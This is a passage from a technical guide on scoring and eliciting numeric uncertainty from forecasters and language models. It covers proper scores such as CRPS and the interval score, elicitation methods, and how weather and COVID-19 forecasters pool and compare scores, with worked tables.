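| $120.00 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 3.22 | 0.92 |
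| $117.60 | 2.57 | 1.84 | 3.25 | 3.80 |
| $130.00 | 6.02 | 9.44 | 3.72 | 50.9 |

If the true price is $117.60, the narrow forecast does better on CRPS because it puts nearly all its probability within a few dollars of that price. But the price is 2.4 spreads from the narrow forecast's center, where the wide forecast has 1.7 times as much density, so the wide forecast does better on the log score.

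The two scores rank the forecasts differently only when the true price is between about $2.20 and $3.30 from the center. The narrow forecast scores better on both when the price is closer than that, and the wide one does when it is further away. For a bell curve, CRPS grows roughly in proportion to a large error, whereas the log score grows with its square. If the true price is $130, the narrow forecast's log score is 50.9, enough to dominate the average of dozens of ordinary answers.

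The log score can favor the less useful of two poor forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed, when the true number is 190. One has a mean of 60 and a spread of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a spread of 27. Lower scores are better, and the log score slightly favors the first forecast, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread gives 190 a higher probability. The weighted interval score favors the second, 87.8 to 103.9, because its quantiles are mostly closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second.

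The best models are often the same whichever score is used. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza forecasting models in six ways, and the same three models ranked highest each time. Two others did fairly well on CRPS but very badly on the log score, because their forecasts were centered roughly in the right place but were far too confident.

The choice depends on what the model states and on which errors matter to users.

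| What the model states | Score | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One quantile | pinball loss | a user needs one safe figure, such as a budget that will be enough 95% of the time |
| One range | interval score | most benchmarks that ask for a range |
| A median and several ranges | weighted interval score | both typical and unusual outcomes matter |
| A distribution or many sampled answers | CRPS | being close has value, or some models give only points |
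| A probability density | log score | one confident and badly wrong answer could be very costly |

### Tolerance bands for distributions

Scoring a distribution by the probability it puts within a tolerance band around the true value isn't proper, because a model can score better by moving all its probability into the single most likely band.

Gneiting and Raftery show how badly this can fail, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, with typical errors about 1.55 times the spread between them. Gneiting and Raftery therefore multiplied the spread by various factors and recorded which gave the best average score.

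| Score | Best multiplier for the spread |
|---|---|
| Interval score for 50% ranges | 1.56 |
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Interval score for 90% ranges | 1.72 |
| Log score | 2.41 |
| Probability within 1 millibar of the true value | 0.02 |

All the proper scores in the table are best with a wider spread. The tolerance-band score is best with almost no spread, so tuning forecasts with it would have made their overconfidence much worse. The log score has the highest multiplier because the five runs sometimes happened to agree closely, and it penalizes the resulting narrow forecasts very heavily.

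Small changes to a proper score can also make it improper. Organizers of a US influenza forecasting challenge cut off log scores at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, and Bracher and colleagues point out that the truncated score is no longer proper. For several seasons the organizers also gave credit for probability assigned to values close to the true one, which was improper too.

### Equal-tailed and shortest ranges

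The interval score rewards equal-tailed ranges, which leave the same probability on each side. A model asked for "a 90% range" might reasonably give the shortest range to which it assigns a 90% probability. The two ranges are identical for a symmetric bell curve but can be very different for a skewed distribution.

Take the earlier belief about a company's number of employees, which has a median of 100 and a long upper tail.

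| 90% range | From | To | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 19 | 518 | 499 | 842 |
| Shortest | 4 | 361 | 358 | 918 |

Both ranges are honest and have the right coverage, but the shorter one scores 9% worse because almost all of its 10% chance of missing is on the upper side, where misses can be large.

Changing the score wouldn't solve this, because Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, for broad classes of distributions, no score makes the shortest range the best report. They left the question open for some narrower classes, including mixtures of bell curves. The shortest range also depends on the scale, since taking the logarithms of its endpoints doesn't generally give the shortest range for the logarithm of the quantity. An evaluator should therefore ask explicitly for the 5th and 95th percentiles, or for a range with a 5% chance that the truth is below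 it and a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

Small counts cause a different problem, which is that several ranges can tie for the best expected score. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example, a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four different 80% ranges tie, each with an expected interval score of 3.

| 80% range | Width | Expected penalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
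| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

A model that knew these probabilities perfectly could therefore have 100% coverage with its 80% ranges. When the answers are small whole numbers, coverage above the stated level doesn't necessarily mean the model is too cautious.

Brehmer and Gneiting also considered ranges of a fixed width, where the forecaster chooses only the position. The best position is the one where the range is most likely to contain the true value, and essentially the only consistent score is whether the range contains it. This is the same as marking a point answer correct if it falls within a fixed number of units of the true value. It is a sound test of whether a model can find the most likely region, but it doesn't test how confident the model is.

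### Making the scores readable

A proper score is hard to interpret on its own. An interval score of 30 can come from a range that is 30 wide and contains the truth, or from a 90% range that is 10 wide and misses by 1. Greenberg also objects that a single terrible answer can ruin a forecaster's total. Capping the score would limit that effect but would make the rule improper, because when the expected score is already at the cap, narrowing the range further would add no penalty.

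It is better to rank models by the proper score and report coverage and average width beside it. Bracher and colleagues recommend splitting the score into the width, the penalty for ranges that were too low, and the penalty for ranges that were too high. If most of the penalty is on one side, the model probably has a systematic error.

*Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) reports these figures for two methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm site. A standard method used only past wind speeds at the site, and a newer one also used measurements from nearby locations. The table shows their 90% ranges for September 2003, in meters per second. Gneiting's interval score for 90% ranges is a fifth of the usual one, so the scores here are five times the published ones.

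| | Standard method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90.6% | 87.4% |
| Average width | 6.37 | 5.15 |
| Average penalty | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Interval score | 8.70 | 7.50 |

The newer method had the better interval score because its ranges were 19% narrower, though the standard method looks better on coverage alone. The newer method missed more often, but its misses were smaller, averaging about 0.9 meters per second compared with 1.2, so the penalties were almost equal. It scored better in all seven months of the test, which would happen by chance only once in 128 times if the two methods were equally good.

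An operator who needs ranges that contain the true value at least 90% of the time might still choose the standard method, or widen the newer method's ranges slightly. An operator who looked only at the interval score wouldn't know there was a choice to make.

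## Asking a model how sure it is of a number

Before evaluators can score a range or a distribution, they have to get one from the model, a step statisticians call elicitation. They can ask the model to state its uncertainty, infer it from repeated answers, or read it from the model's internal calculations, but each method has drawbacks.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Cost | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
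| Range | asks for a lower and an upper bound together | one reply | ranges tend to be too narrow |
| Separate quantiles | asks for each bound in its own question | one reply per bound | the bounds can contradict each other |
| Parameters | asks for a type of distribution and its parameters | one reply | parameters are easy to misstate |
| Sampling | asks the same question many times | 20 or more replies | a repeated mistake looks like certainty |
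| Token probabilities | reads the probability of each piece of text in the number | access to those probabilities | they describe the model's wording, which may not match the odds |
| Probe | trains a small model on the network's internal activations | open weights and training data | it works less well on unfamiliar data |

### Asking for a range or for each bound

The simplest method is to ask the model for both ends of a range at once. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for an estimate and a 95% range, and every model's ranges were far too narrow.

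People have the same problem, and how bad it is depends on how the question is asked. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people about facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave the range directly and 57% of the time when they gave each bound separately. In the second format, they gave one number that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and another that it had a 90% chance of falling below. Both formats describe the same range, so a consistent person would give the same bounds.

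The psychologist Anders Winman and colleagues suggest that people recall a small sample of similar cases and treat its spread as the spread of all cases. If someone remembers five cases and gives the range from lowest to highest, that range would include a sixth case only two thirds of the time. In their simulation, this habit produces extreme overconfidence when people choose a range themselves but almost none when they judge the probability of a range they are given. Murphy and Winkler's four weather forecasters showed the opposite pattern.

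Two other formats have reduced overconfidence in people. In a dissertation, Haran divided all the possible values into bins and asked people for the probability of each, which sometimes removed the overconfidence entirely. *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time.

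It isn't clear that any of this carries over to language models. In the nearest test, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked for five estimates instead of one. On two kinds of probability question with known answers, asking for a weight with each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 and 2.05 percentage points, compared with asking for five estimates alone. Asking for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, because using the weights to average a given set of five, instead of taking a plain mean, changed the error by less than 0.1 points. Earlier results were mixed too. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

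An evaluator can test the two-bound format by asking the same questions both ways and comparing the interval scores. Asking for the bounds in separate conversations prevents one from influencing the other, but the lower bound can then be above the upper one. Suppose a model gives $130 as the 5th percentile of a price and $120 as the 95th. Swapping them reduces the total pinball loss by 0.9 times the gap, or $9, whatever the true price. A scoring program that sorts the bounds therefore improves the model's answers, and the evaluator should report how often it did so.

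An evaluator can also show the model a range and ask how likely the range is to contain the true value. The model's answer may depend on whether the range is presented as its own or as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's.

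### Asking for the parameters of a distribution

A model can also name a type of distribution and give its parameters. An evaluator can then calculate any quantile from a single reply and use any of the scores for distributions. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used this method for statistics such as the average weight of a group of patients. The models always chose a bell curve, a lognormal distribution or a beta distribution, which suits proportions. Renda and colleagues also compared other elicitation methods, which brought modest improvements according to Hobor and colleagues.

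The method requires the model to know what each parameter means. For a lognormal belief with a median of 100 employees, the first parameter is the logarithm of 100, about 4.6. If a model gives 100 instead, the implied median has 44 digits. Confusing the variance with the standard deviation is harder to notice. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the variance is 0.04, and a program that reads the variance as the standard deviation will make the distribution five times too narrow.

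The evaluator can catch many of these mistakes by also asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles and checking them against the parameters. Renda and colleagues dropped a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from their main comparison because it misread the units.

### Asking the same question many times

With sampling, the evaluator doesn't need to ask the model how sure it is. The evaluator asks the model the same question in many separate conversations, with random output switched on, and uses the spread of the answers as the distribution.

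Estimating a wide range takes quite a few answers. If *n* answers come independently from the same continuous distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest will contain the next answer with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That is 67% for five answers and 90% for 19. Models that reason at length can use many tokens (pieces of text) to produce that many answers. In one comparison by researchers at the Bank of England, a reasoning model used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer and a similar model without reasoning used eight. At those rates, 19 answers would take about 34,000 tokens from the first model and about 150 from the second.

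The spread also depends on the sampling settings. A higher "temperature" makes unlikely text more common, which usually widens the spread even though the model is unchanged. Many programs also use top-p, which at 0.95 drops the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each step. A number written as five separate digits could lose up to 23% of its distribution. An evaluator should switch top-p off when measuring uncertainty, and publish the temperature.

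### Reading token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so in principle an evaluator can read its distribution directly. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the probability of the answer 42 is

P(4) × P(2 after 4) × P(end after 42)

Getting the whole distribution takes many such calculations. Even if the answer is known to have three digits, the evaluator needs 100 sets of probabilities: one for the first digit, nine for the second and 90 for the third. The first digit alone is misleading, because a model that gives equal chances to 99 and 101 splits its probability between 9 and 1, which looks like a large disagreement. The evaluator also has to add up the probabilities of different ways of writing the same number, such as "1000" and "1,000". If the model reasons before answering, its final number may repeat one it has already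 written, with a probability close to 100% however uncertain the reasoning was.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) tests whether token probabilities match odds stated in the prompt. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with a color. Red should get just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

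They tested 12 models on marbles, on similar word problems, and on choosing a whole number at random from an interval. The table shows the average distance between the models' probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| | Marbles | Word problems | Random whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 12 models | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Always 70% for the more likely option | 0.15 | 0.17 | not applicable |

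A fixed 70/30 guess beat every model on both tasks where it could be used. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. GPT-4o mini often favored the first color mentioned and Llama 3.1 8B the second, regardless of the numbers of marbles. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the open models' probabilities had only about half the entropy (a measure of spread) of the correct probabilities. They were more spread out before it, but much of the probability went to words that weren't valid answers.

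These models date from 2023 and 2024. The questions also gave the odds, so the results don't measure uncertainty about facts. They do show that evaluators need to check token probabilities against outcomes before assuming they are calibrated. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that the probabilities can still help to correct ranges that are too narrow.

### A probe that predicts the model's own spread

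In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used a probe to predict the distribution of a language model's numeric answers before the model had written any of them. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a larger network's activations, the numbers that network computes as it processes text. "Autoregression" is the usual process of writing one token after another.

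Llama-2-7B was given sequences of 3 to 40 numbers and continued each one 100 times. The probe read the activations from the model's last eight layers at the final token of the sequence. One version predicted the mean and median of the 100 answers and the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at each step. Another was trained with the pinball loss to predict seven quantiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. Because the numbers varied widely in size, the probe estimated each target's order of magnitude as well as its value.

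Some sequences were synthetic, such as noisy sine waves. About 45,000 came from 31 real datasets, including US births and airline passengers. The table shows how often the probe's 90% ranges contained the model's own sampled answers.

| Training data | Test data | Coverage of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | new synthetic sequences | 90.5% to 91.3% |
| Sequences from all the real datasets | other sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
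| Sequences from four fifths of the real datasets | the remaining datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic sequences | real sequences | 67.7% |

The probe is therefore accurate on data like its training data and much less accurate on other data. It took 0.03 seconds to produce a median, compared with 3.3 seconds to sample 100 answers. But Piskorz and colleagues needed 100 sampled answers for every training sequence, so the probe saves time only if the evaluator reuses it many times. Each model needs its own probe, and the evaluator needs access to the model's activations.

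### A model's own spread and its real error

Piskorz and colleagues measured coverage against the model's answers rather than the number that actually came next. A probe could therefore predict a model's distribution perfectly and still give ranges that are far too narrow for the actual numbers.

Suppose a model's repeated answers to each question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and the center of those answers differs from the true value by an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. A 90% range based on the model's answers extends 3.3% either side of their center and contains 90% of the answers but only 49% of the true values. Taking more samples or training a better probe would give a more precise estimate of the 2% but would not reduce the 5%.

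The same problem affects sampling. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction in 19 of 20 radiation calculations, and a model that repeats a mistake this consistently will look certain. Spread across samples can still be a useful warning if the questions with the most varied answers also have the largest errors. An evaluator has to check that on questions with known answers.

Piskorz and colleagues compared single predictions with the actual next value, on synthetic sequences between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.056 for the probe's median, 0.055 for the median of the model's samples and 0.067 for the greedy answer, which is the model's single most likely text. The probe reproduced the model's accuracy almost exactly, including its mistakes. Because the greedy answer was less accurate than the median of the samples, an evaluator who collects only greedy answers would slightly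 underrate the model.

### When activations beat the stated number

A probe can also learn from true values instead of the model's answers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried this in *Revealing economic facts*, using statistics about regions and companies. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and compared its written answers with the estimates of a linear model trained on its activations. For US counties, they tested the linear model only on states it had not been trained on.

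The table shows rank correlations between the estimates and the true values. A score of 1 means the estimates put the counties or companies in exactly the right order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to the true one.

| Statistic | Written answer | Linear model on activations |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
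| Businesses per 100,000 people in a county | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Company's total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Company's price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The written answers did as well as the linear model on common statistics, and many of the written populations were exactly right. On rarer statistics, the written answers clustered around a few values, while the linear model's estimates varied more realistically. The linear model did better than the written answers on nearly every statistic, with only 50 true values to learn from.

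One objection is that the linear model had seen true values and the language model had not. Those values gave the linear model the right scale and typical level, which a rank correlation does not measure. But they could also have taught it which features of a county go with, say, a high density of businesses. The linear model may therefore be combining general facts about the county rather than retrieving a statistic the language model had learned. Activations from a prompt containing only a company's name worked about as well for most company statistics, which fits this explanation.

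In another test, Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network without any true values for the statistic they wanted to estimate. Instead, they used the true values of other statistics and the language model's own written answers for the target statistic. The network's estimates beat those written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points of rank correlation, so the activations contained at least some useful information that the written answers left out.

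A poor stated number is therefore weak evidence that a model has no relevant information. The stated number is still the right thing to grade when measuring how well a model serves users, because they see only the written answer. A probe can help show what the model could estimate with better prompting or training, but evaluators should report its score separately. Buckmann and colleagues' scores measure only whether estimates are in the right order, so they don't show how large either method's errors were.

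### Hedged numbers in free text

Models often hedge without giving a range that a program can score. An evaluator should record only what the reply states.

| Reply | What to record | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| "about 30%" | a point answer of 30%, marked as hedged | size of the error |
| "between 25% and 35%" | a range with no confidence level | ask for the level, then use the interval score |
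| "more than a million" | a lower bound with no confidence level | ask for the level, then use the pinball loss |
| "I'm not certain, but perhaps 30%" | a point answer of 30%, marked as hedged | size of the error |
| "hundreds" | no usable number | ask for a number |

Turning "about 30%" into a range would make the score depend on the evaluator's guess at how wide the range should be. If the true value is 37%, a 90% range from 25% to 35% gets an interval score of 50, while one from 20% to 40% gets 20. The point error is 7 percentage points either way. The evaluator can compare the errors of hedged and unhedged answers, and if they are equally large, "about" doesn't help a reader predict how far off an answer is.

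"More than a million" is true whether the correct number is 1.2 million or 50 million, so marking it right or wrong rewards uselessly low bounds. If the model gives 95% confidence when asked, one million is its 5th percentile for the number. On a log scale, the pinball loss is then 0.009 if the truth is 1.2 million, 0.196 if it is 50 million and 0.100 if it is 900,000. The loss is therefore larger for a bound that is far too low than for one that is slightly too high.

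A follow-up question can change the model's estimate, so the evaluator should keep the first reply and score the two separately.

### Extracting the number and its unit

A program that takes the first number from "In 2019 the county had 1.2 million people" will return 2019. Buckmann and colleagues removed dates and thousands separators and converted the units. They then took the first number if the prompt was a plain question, because models tended to answer those before explaining, and the last number for other prompts, where models explained first.

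Asking for a fixed format avoids most of this work. To get a single probability, Jhang asked for a last line reading "Probability: NN%", with a number from 0 to 100. The format also settles whether "0.3" means 0.3% or 30%. In a later part of the study, the program could read 2,556 of 2,560 replies on the first attempt. For large quantities, the prompt should specify the unit and require the number in full, so that "1.2" can't mean 1.2 million.

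Buckmann and colleagues discarded implausible answers, such as an unemployment rate above 50%, to reduce noise. That is reasonable for comparing two methods, but it would make a benchmark of numeric claims too lenient. The benchmark should count an absurd number as an error, provided the program has read the reply correctly.

### Recording why there is no answer

A number can be missing because the model refused, asked for clarification, ran out of tokens or wrote something the program couldn't read. Hobor and colleagues' results show why the evaluator should record the reason. They asked most of their models 400 questions at several levels of reasoning effort.

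| Model | Reasoning effort | Questions answered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | low | 11% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | high | 100% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | low | 78.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | high | 100% | 20.9% |

Hobor and colleagues attribute both models' apparent gain in accuracy at low effort mainly to the questions they answered, which tended to be easier. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 98% of the questions at every level, and its median error stayed at about 23%. DeepSeek-Reasoner left hard questions unanswered because it used up its 2,000-token limit on reasoning before giving an answer, which an evaluator can fix by raising the limit.

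Refusals also depend on the wording. When Buckmann and colleagues prompted the model with unfinished sentences about companies' debt-to-equity ratios, it gave a number every time. When they asked ordinary questions, it gave one 79% of the time, although they had instructed it to give its best estimate if it didn't know. An evaluator who gets a refusal can ask once more for a best estimate and a 90% range, and record both replies. The first shows how the model responds to an ordinary user's question, and the second whether it could have given a useful number.

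## Pooling scores and comparing models, as weather and epidemic forecasters do

Weather centers and epidemic forecasters score thousands of forecasts at a time and use the averages to choose between models. People who evaluate language models can use most of the same methods. But the averages can be misleading when the correct answers differ greatly in size, when models skip some questions, or when there are too few questions to rule out chance.

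### How a weather center judges an upgrade

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs form an ensemble, a set of sampled answers that the center can score with CRPS. ECMWF upgraded the model in November 2024. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that CRPS for winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere improved by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. For wind speed, the improvements were 12% and 6%.

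Part of the improvement in wind forecast scores came from a wider spread among the runs. ECMWF later noticed that some individual runs gave rather extreme scenarios, and it will probably reduce the spread a little in a later version.

CRPS can also be used to train models. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a machine-learning weather model to minimize a version of CRPS. The model's medium-range forecasts beat those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times.

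Their version corrects for the number of samples, which affects language models' scores too. The usual formula gives the same model a worse score when there are fewer samples. In the earlier example, the five ticket prices scored $1.48 partly because the average distance between two answers, $7.20, included the zero distance between each answer and itself. A "fair" version leaves those zeros out, which raises the average distance to $9.00 and lowers the score to $0.58.

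The fair version gives a perfect score if four of five answers are exactly right, no matter how wrong the fifth is. Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" version that avoids this problem. An evaluator can instead draw the same number of answers from every model and use the ordinary formula.

### Skill against a baseline

An average score can improve because the forecasts got better or because the weather got easier to predict. Haiden and colleagues separate the two by comparing against a persistence forecast, which assumes that conditions will stay as they are. In the southern hemisphere, the errors of ECMWF's six-day forecasts fell to a record low, but persistence also became more accurate, so easier weather probably explains some of the gain. In the northern hemisphere, ECMWF's errors reached a record low even though persistence did worse, which is much better evidence that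 the forecasts improved.

Forecasters usually express the comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's average score / baseline's average score)

Skill is 100% for perfect forecasts, zero for forecasts that score the same as the baseline, and negative for forecasts that score worse. ECMWF's *Lead time of continuous ranked probability skill score (CRPSS)* charts how many days ahead its temperature forecasts go before their skill falls to 25%.

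Dividing the model's average error by the baseline's is safer than averaging the ratios for single questions, because a question's ratio can be enormous if the baseline is almost exactly right on it.

*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains that the simplest baseline is the record of past values, which meteorologists call climatology. For fact questions, which have no such record, similar cases can take its place. For the population of a country, the baseline's 90% range could run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all other countries' populations. A model with zero skill then does no better on Japan than a baseline that uses only the fact that Japan is a country. OpenEstimate instead uses a baseline built from five data points.

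A stronger baseline is appropriate when deciding whether to replace an existing system. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* tested new ways of combining US influenza forecasts against the combination already in use.

### A scorecard for 28 epidemic models

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of US deaths from research groups, companies and individuals. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Bracher and colleagues note that the Hub couldn't use the log score because these quantiles don't give a full density, so it used the weighted interval score instead.

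Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. Their baseline used the latest week's deaths as its median and set its ranges from past weekly changes. The Hub's ensemble combined the submitted models' forecasts. For most of the period, it took the median of those forecasts at each quantile. The table shows some results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states. The last two columns are relative to the baseline, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

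| Model | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges | Absolute error | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 11% | 34% | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 2.74 | 3.17 |

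Each column shows something the others don't. Covid19Sim-Simulator's point forecasts were 15% better than the baseline's, but its ranges were so narrow that its weighted interval score was slightly worse. The epiforecasts-ensemble1 model had coverage close to the baseline's but the worst score of all 28 models.

Scores against the baseline also changed with the forecast horizon. Longer forecasts were less accurate, and the baseline's average score nearly doubled, from 35.8 one week ahead to 70.1 four weeks ahead. But the models improved more on the baseline's simple rule at the longer horizon, with 19 beating it at four weeks compared with 11 at one week.

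Some forecasters give only point forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* plotted these forecasters' absolute errors on the same chart as the other models' weighted interval scores, since the two are comparable.

The Hub published every forecast along with the analysis code, so anyone can recompute the scores. This is worth copying because even specialists make scoring mistakes. In *Correction*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) revised the weighted interval scores for their two example hospital-bed forecasts from 103.9 and 87.8 to 105.3 and 88.9, which didn't change the ranking.

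### When models skip questions

Many teams forecast only some weeks or some states. Cramer and colleagues required each model to have eligible forecasts for at least 47 of the 79 weeks. They also left territories such as Guam out of the averages, because models could easily predict zero or very few deaths there, which would have made any model that included them look more accurate.

They dealt with the remaining gaps by comparing models in pairs, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* also does. For each pair, the evaluator divides one model's average score by the other's, using only the questions both answered. A model's result is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models, including the ratio of 1 to itself. Dividing this result by the baseline's gives the model's relative score.

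Suppose a benchmark has ten easy questions and ten hard ones, and model X refuses the hard ones. Lower scores are better.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Plain average | Pairwise relative score | Relative score with refusals filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | refused | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Model Y | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

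The plain average makes model X look more than twice as good as model Y, although X did worse on every question they both answered. The pairwise score ranks them correctly. But it also rates model X as 10% better than the baseline overall, which is accurate only if X would have kept this advantage on the hard questions.

The last column replaces each refusal with the baseline's answer, so a refusal gets the baseline's score. The rule stays proper because refusing is the same as stating the baseline's range. This suits a benchmark meant to encourage models to answer whenever they can improve on the baseline. The pairwise score is better when an answer is missing for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a server failure.

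### Charting where the truth fell

A histogram can show what is wrong with a model's stated uncertainty. Suppose a model gives its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each of 200 questions. These five numbers divide the possible values into six ranges, and the evaluator counts how often the true value falls in each. The table shows the counts expected from a calibrated model and three common patterns.

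| | Below 5th | 5th to 25th | 25th to 50th | 50th to 75th | 75th to 95th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Ranges too narrow | 38 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| Ranges too wide | 2 | 26 | 72 | 72 | 26 | 2 |
| Answers too high | 30 | 62 | 52 | 36 | 17 | 3 |

Chance alone moves these counts. A calibrated model would usually have between 4 and 16 true values in each of the outer groups.

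The histogram for the last row shows nearly all the misses on one side, so the model should lower its answers. Someone who knew only that the ranges contain the truth 83.5% of the time might widen them instead. An evaluator who has only 90% ranges can still count misses below and above separately, and should expect about 5% of each if the ranges are well calibrated.

The evaluator sorts the sampled answers and counts how many are below the true value. With 19 answers, the true value has 20 possible positions, and each should occur 5% of the time. Language models often repeat the same number, so the true value may tie with several answers. Evaluators usually then choose one of the tied positions at random.

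*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* plots the same information as a line showing the share of outcomes that fell below each of the 23 quantiles. That share should be 5% for the 5th percentile, 50% for the median and so on.

### Splitting a score into reliability and resolution

A model can get a poor score because its stated probabilities are wrong or because it can't tell one case from another. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy devised a way to separate these two causes in the Brier score.

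Suppose a model states the probability that each of 20 companies has more than 1,000 employees. It states 90% for ten companies, and seven of them have more than 1,000. It states 10% for the other ten, and three of them have more than 1,000. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This is half of Brier's original total because it counts only one of the two outcomes.

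1. The stated probabilities score 0.25.
2. Replacing them with the observed frequencies, 70% and 30%, gives 0.21.
3. Stating the overall frequency, 50%, for every company gives 0.25.

The improvement from step 1 to step 2 is the miscalibration, 0.04. Meteorologists call this component reliability, although a smaller value is better. The improvement from step 3 to step 2 is the resolution, also 0.04, and a larger value is better. The score in step 3 is the uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. Together they give back the original score:

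0.25 = 0.04 (miscalibration) − 0.04 (resolution) + 0.25 (uncertainty)

The model can tell the companies apart, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit, so it scores no better than someone who says 50% every time. Correcting the probabilities would improve the model's score but not that person's.

The same three steps work for CRPS in principle, but step 2 is harder because it needs a group of questions with the same forecast, and models rarely state exactly the same distribution twice. If every forecast is in its own group, the "observed frequencies" for each group are just the true answer to its one question. The corrected forecast is then perfect, and the method counts the whole score as miscalibration.

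In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) solve this by assuming that true values tend to be higher when the stated distribution is higher. They fit the corrected distributions under that constraint, which pools information across similar forecasts. The components of their decomposition can't be negative, unlike those of Hersbach's popular earlier method.

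Evaluators should apply the split only to questions of the same type. In a benchmark that mixes populations with ticket prices, step 3 would use one distribution for both. Any model would then appear to have excellent resolution just for giving larger numbers for populations than for ticket prices.

### Pooling questions of different sizes

Suppose two models answer six questions. Each model is within 5% of the true value on three of them, so a grader that marks answers within 5% as right and all others as wrong scores both models at 50%. The last two columns give the interval score on a log scale for the models' 90% ranges.

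| Quantity | True value | Model A: answer (range) | Model B: answer (range) | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge length, meters | 500 | 510 (450–560) | 495 (480–510) | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Town population | 40,000 | 41,000 (36,000–46,000) | 40,800 (39,000–42,000) | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Museum visitors | 200,000 | 196,000 (170,000–225,000) | 150,000 (140,000–165,000) | 0.28 | 4.01 |
| Ferry ticket, dollars | 25 | 28 (22–34) | 26 (24–28) | 0.44 | 0.15 |
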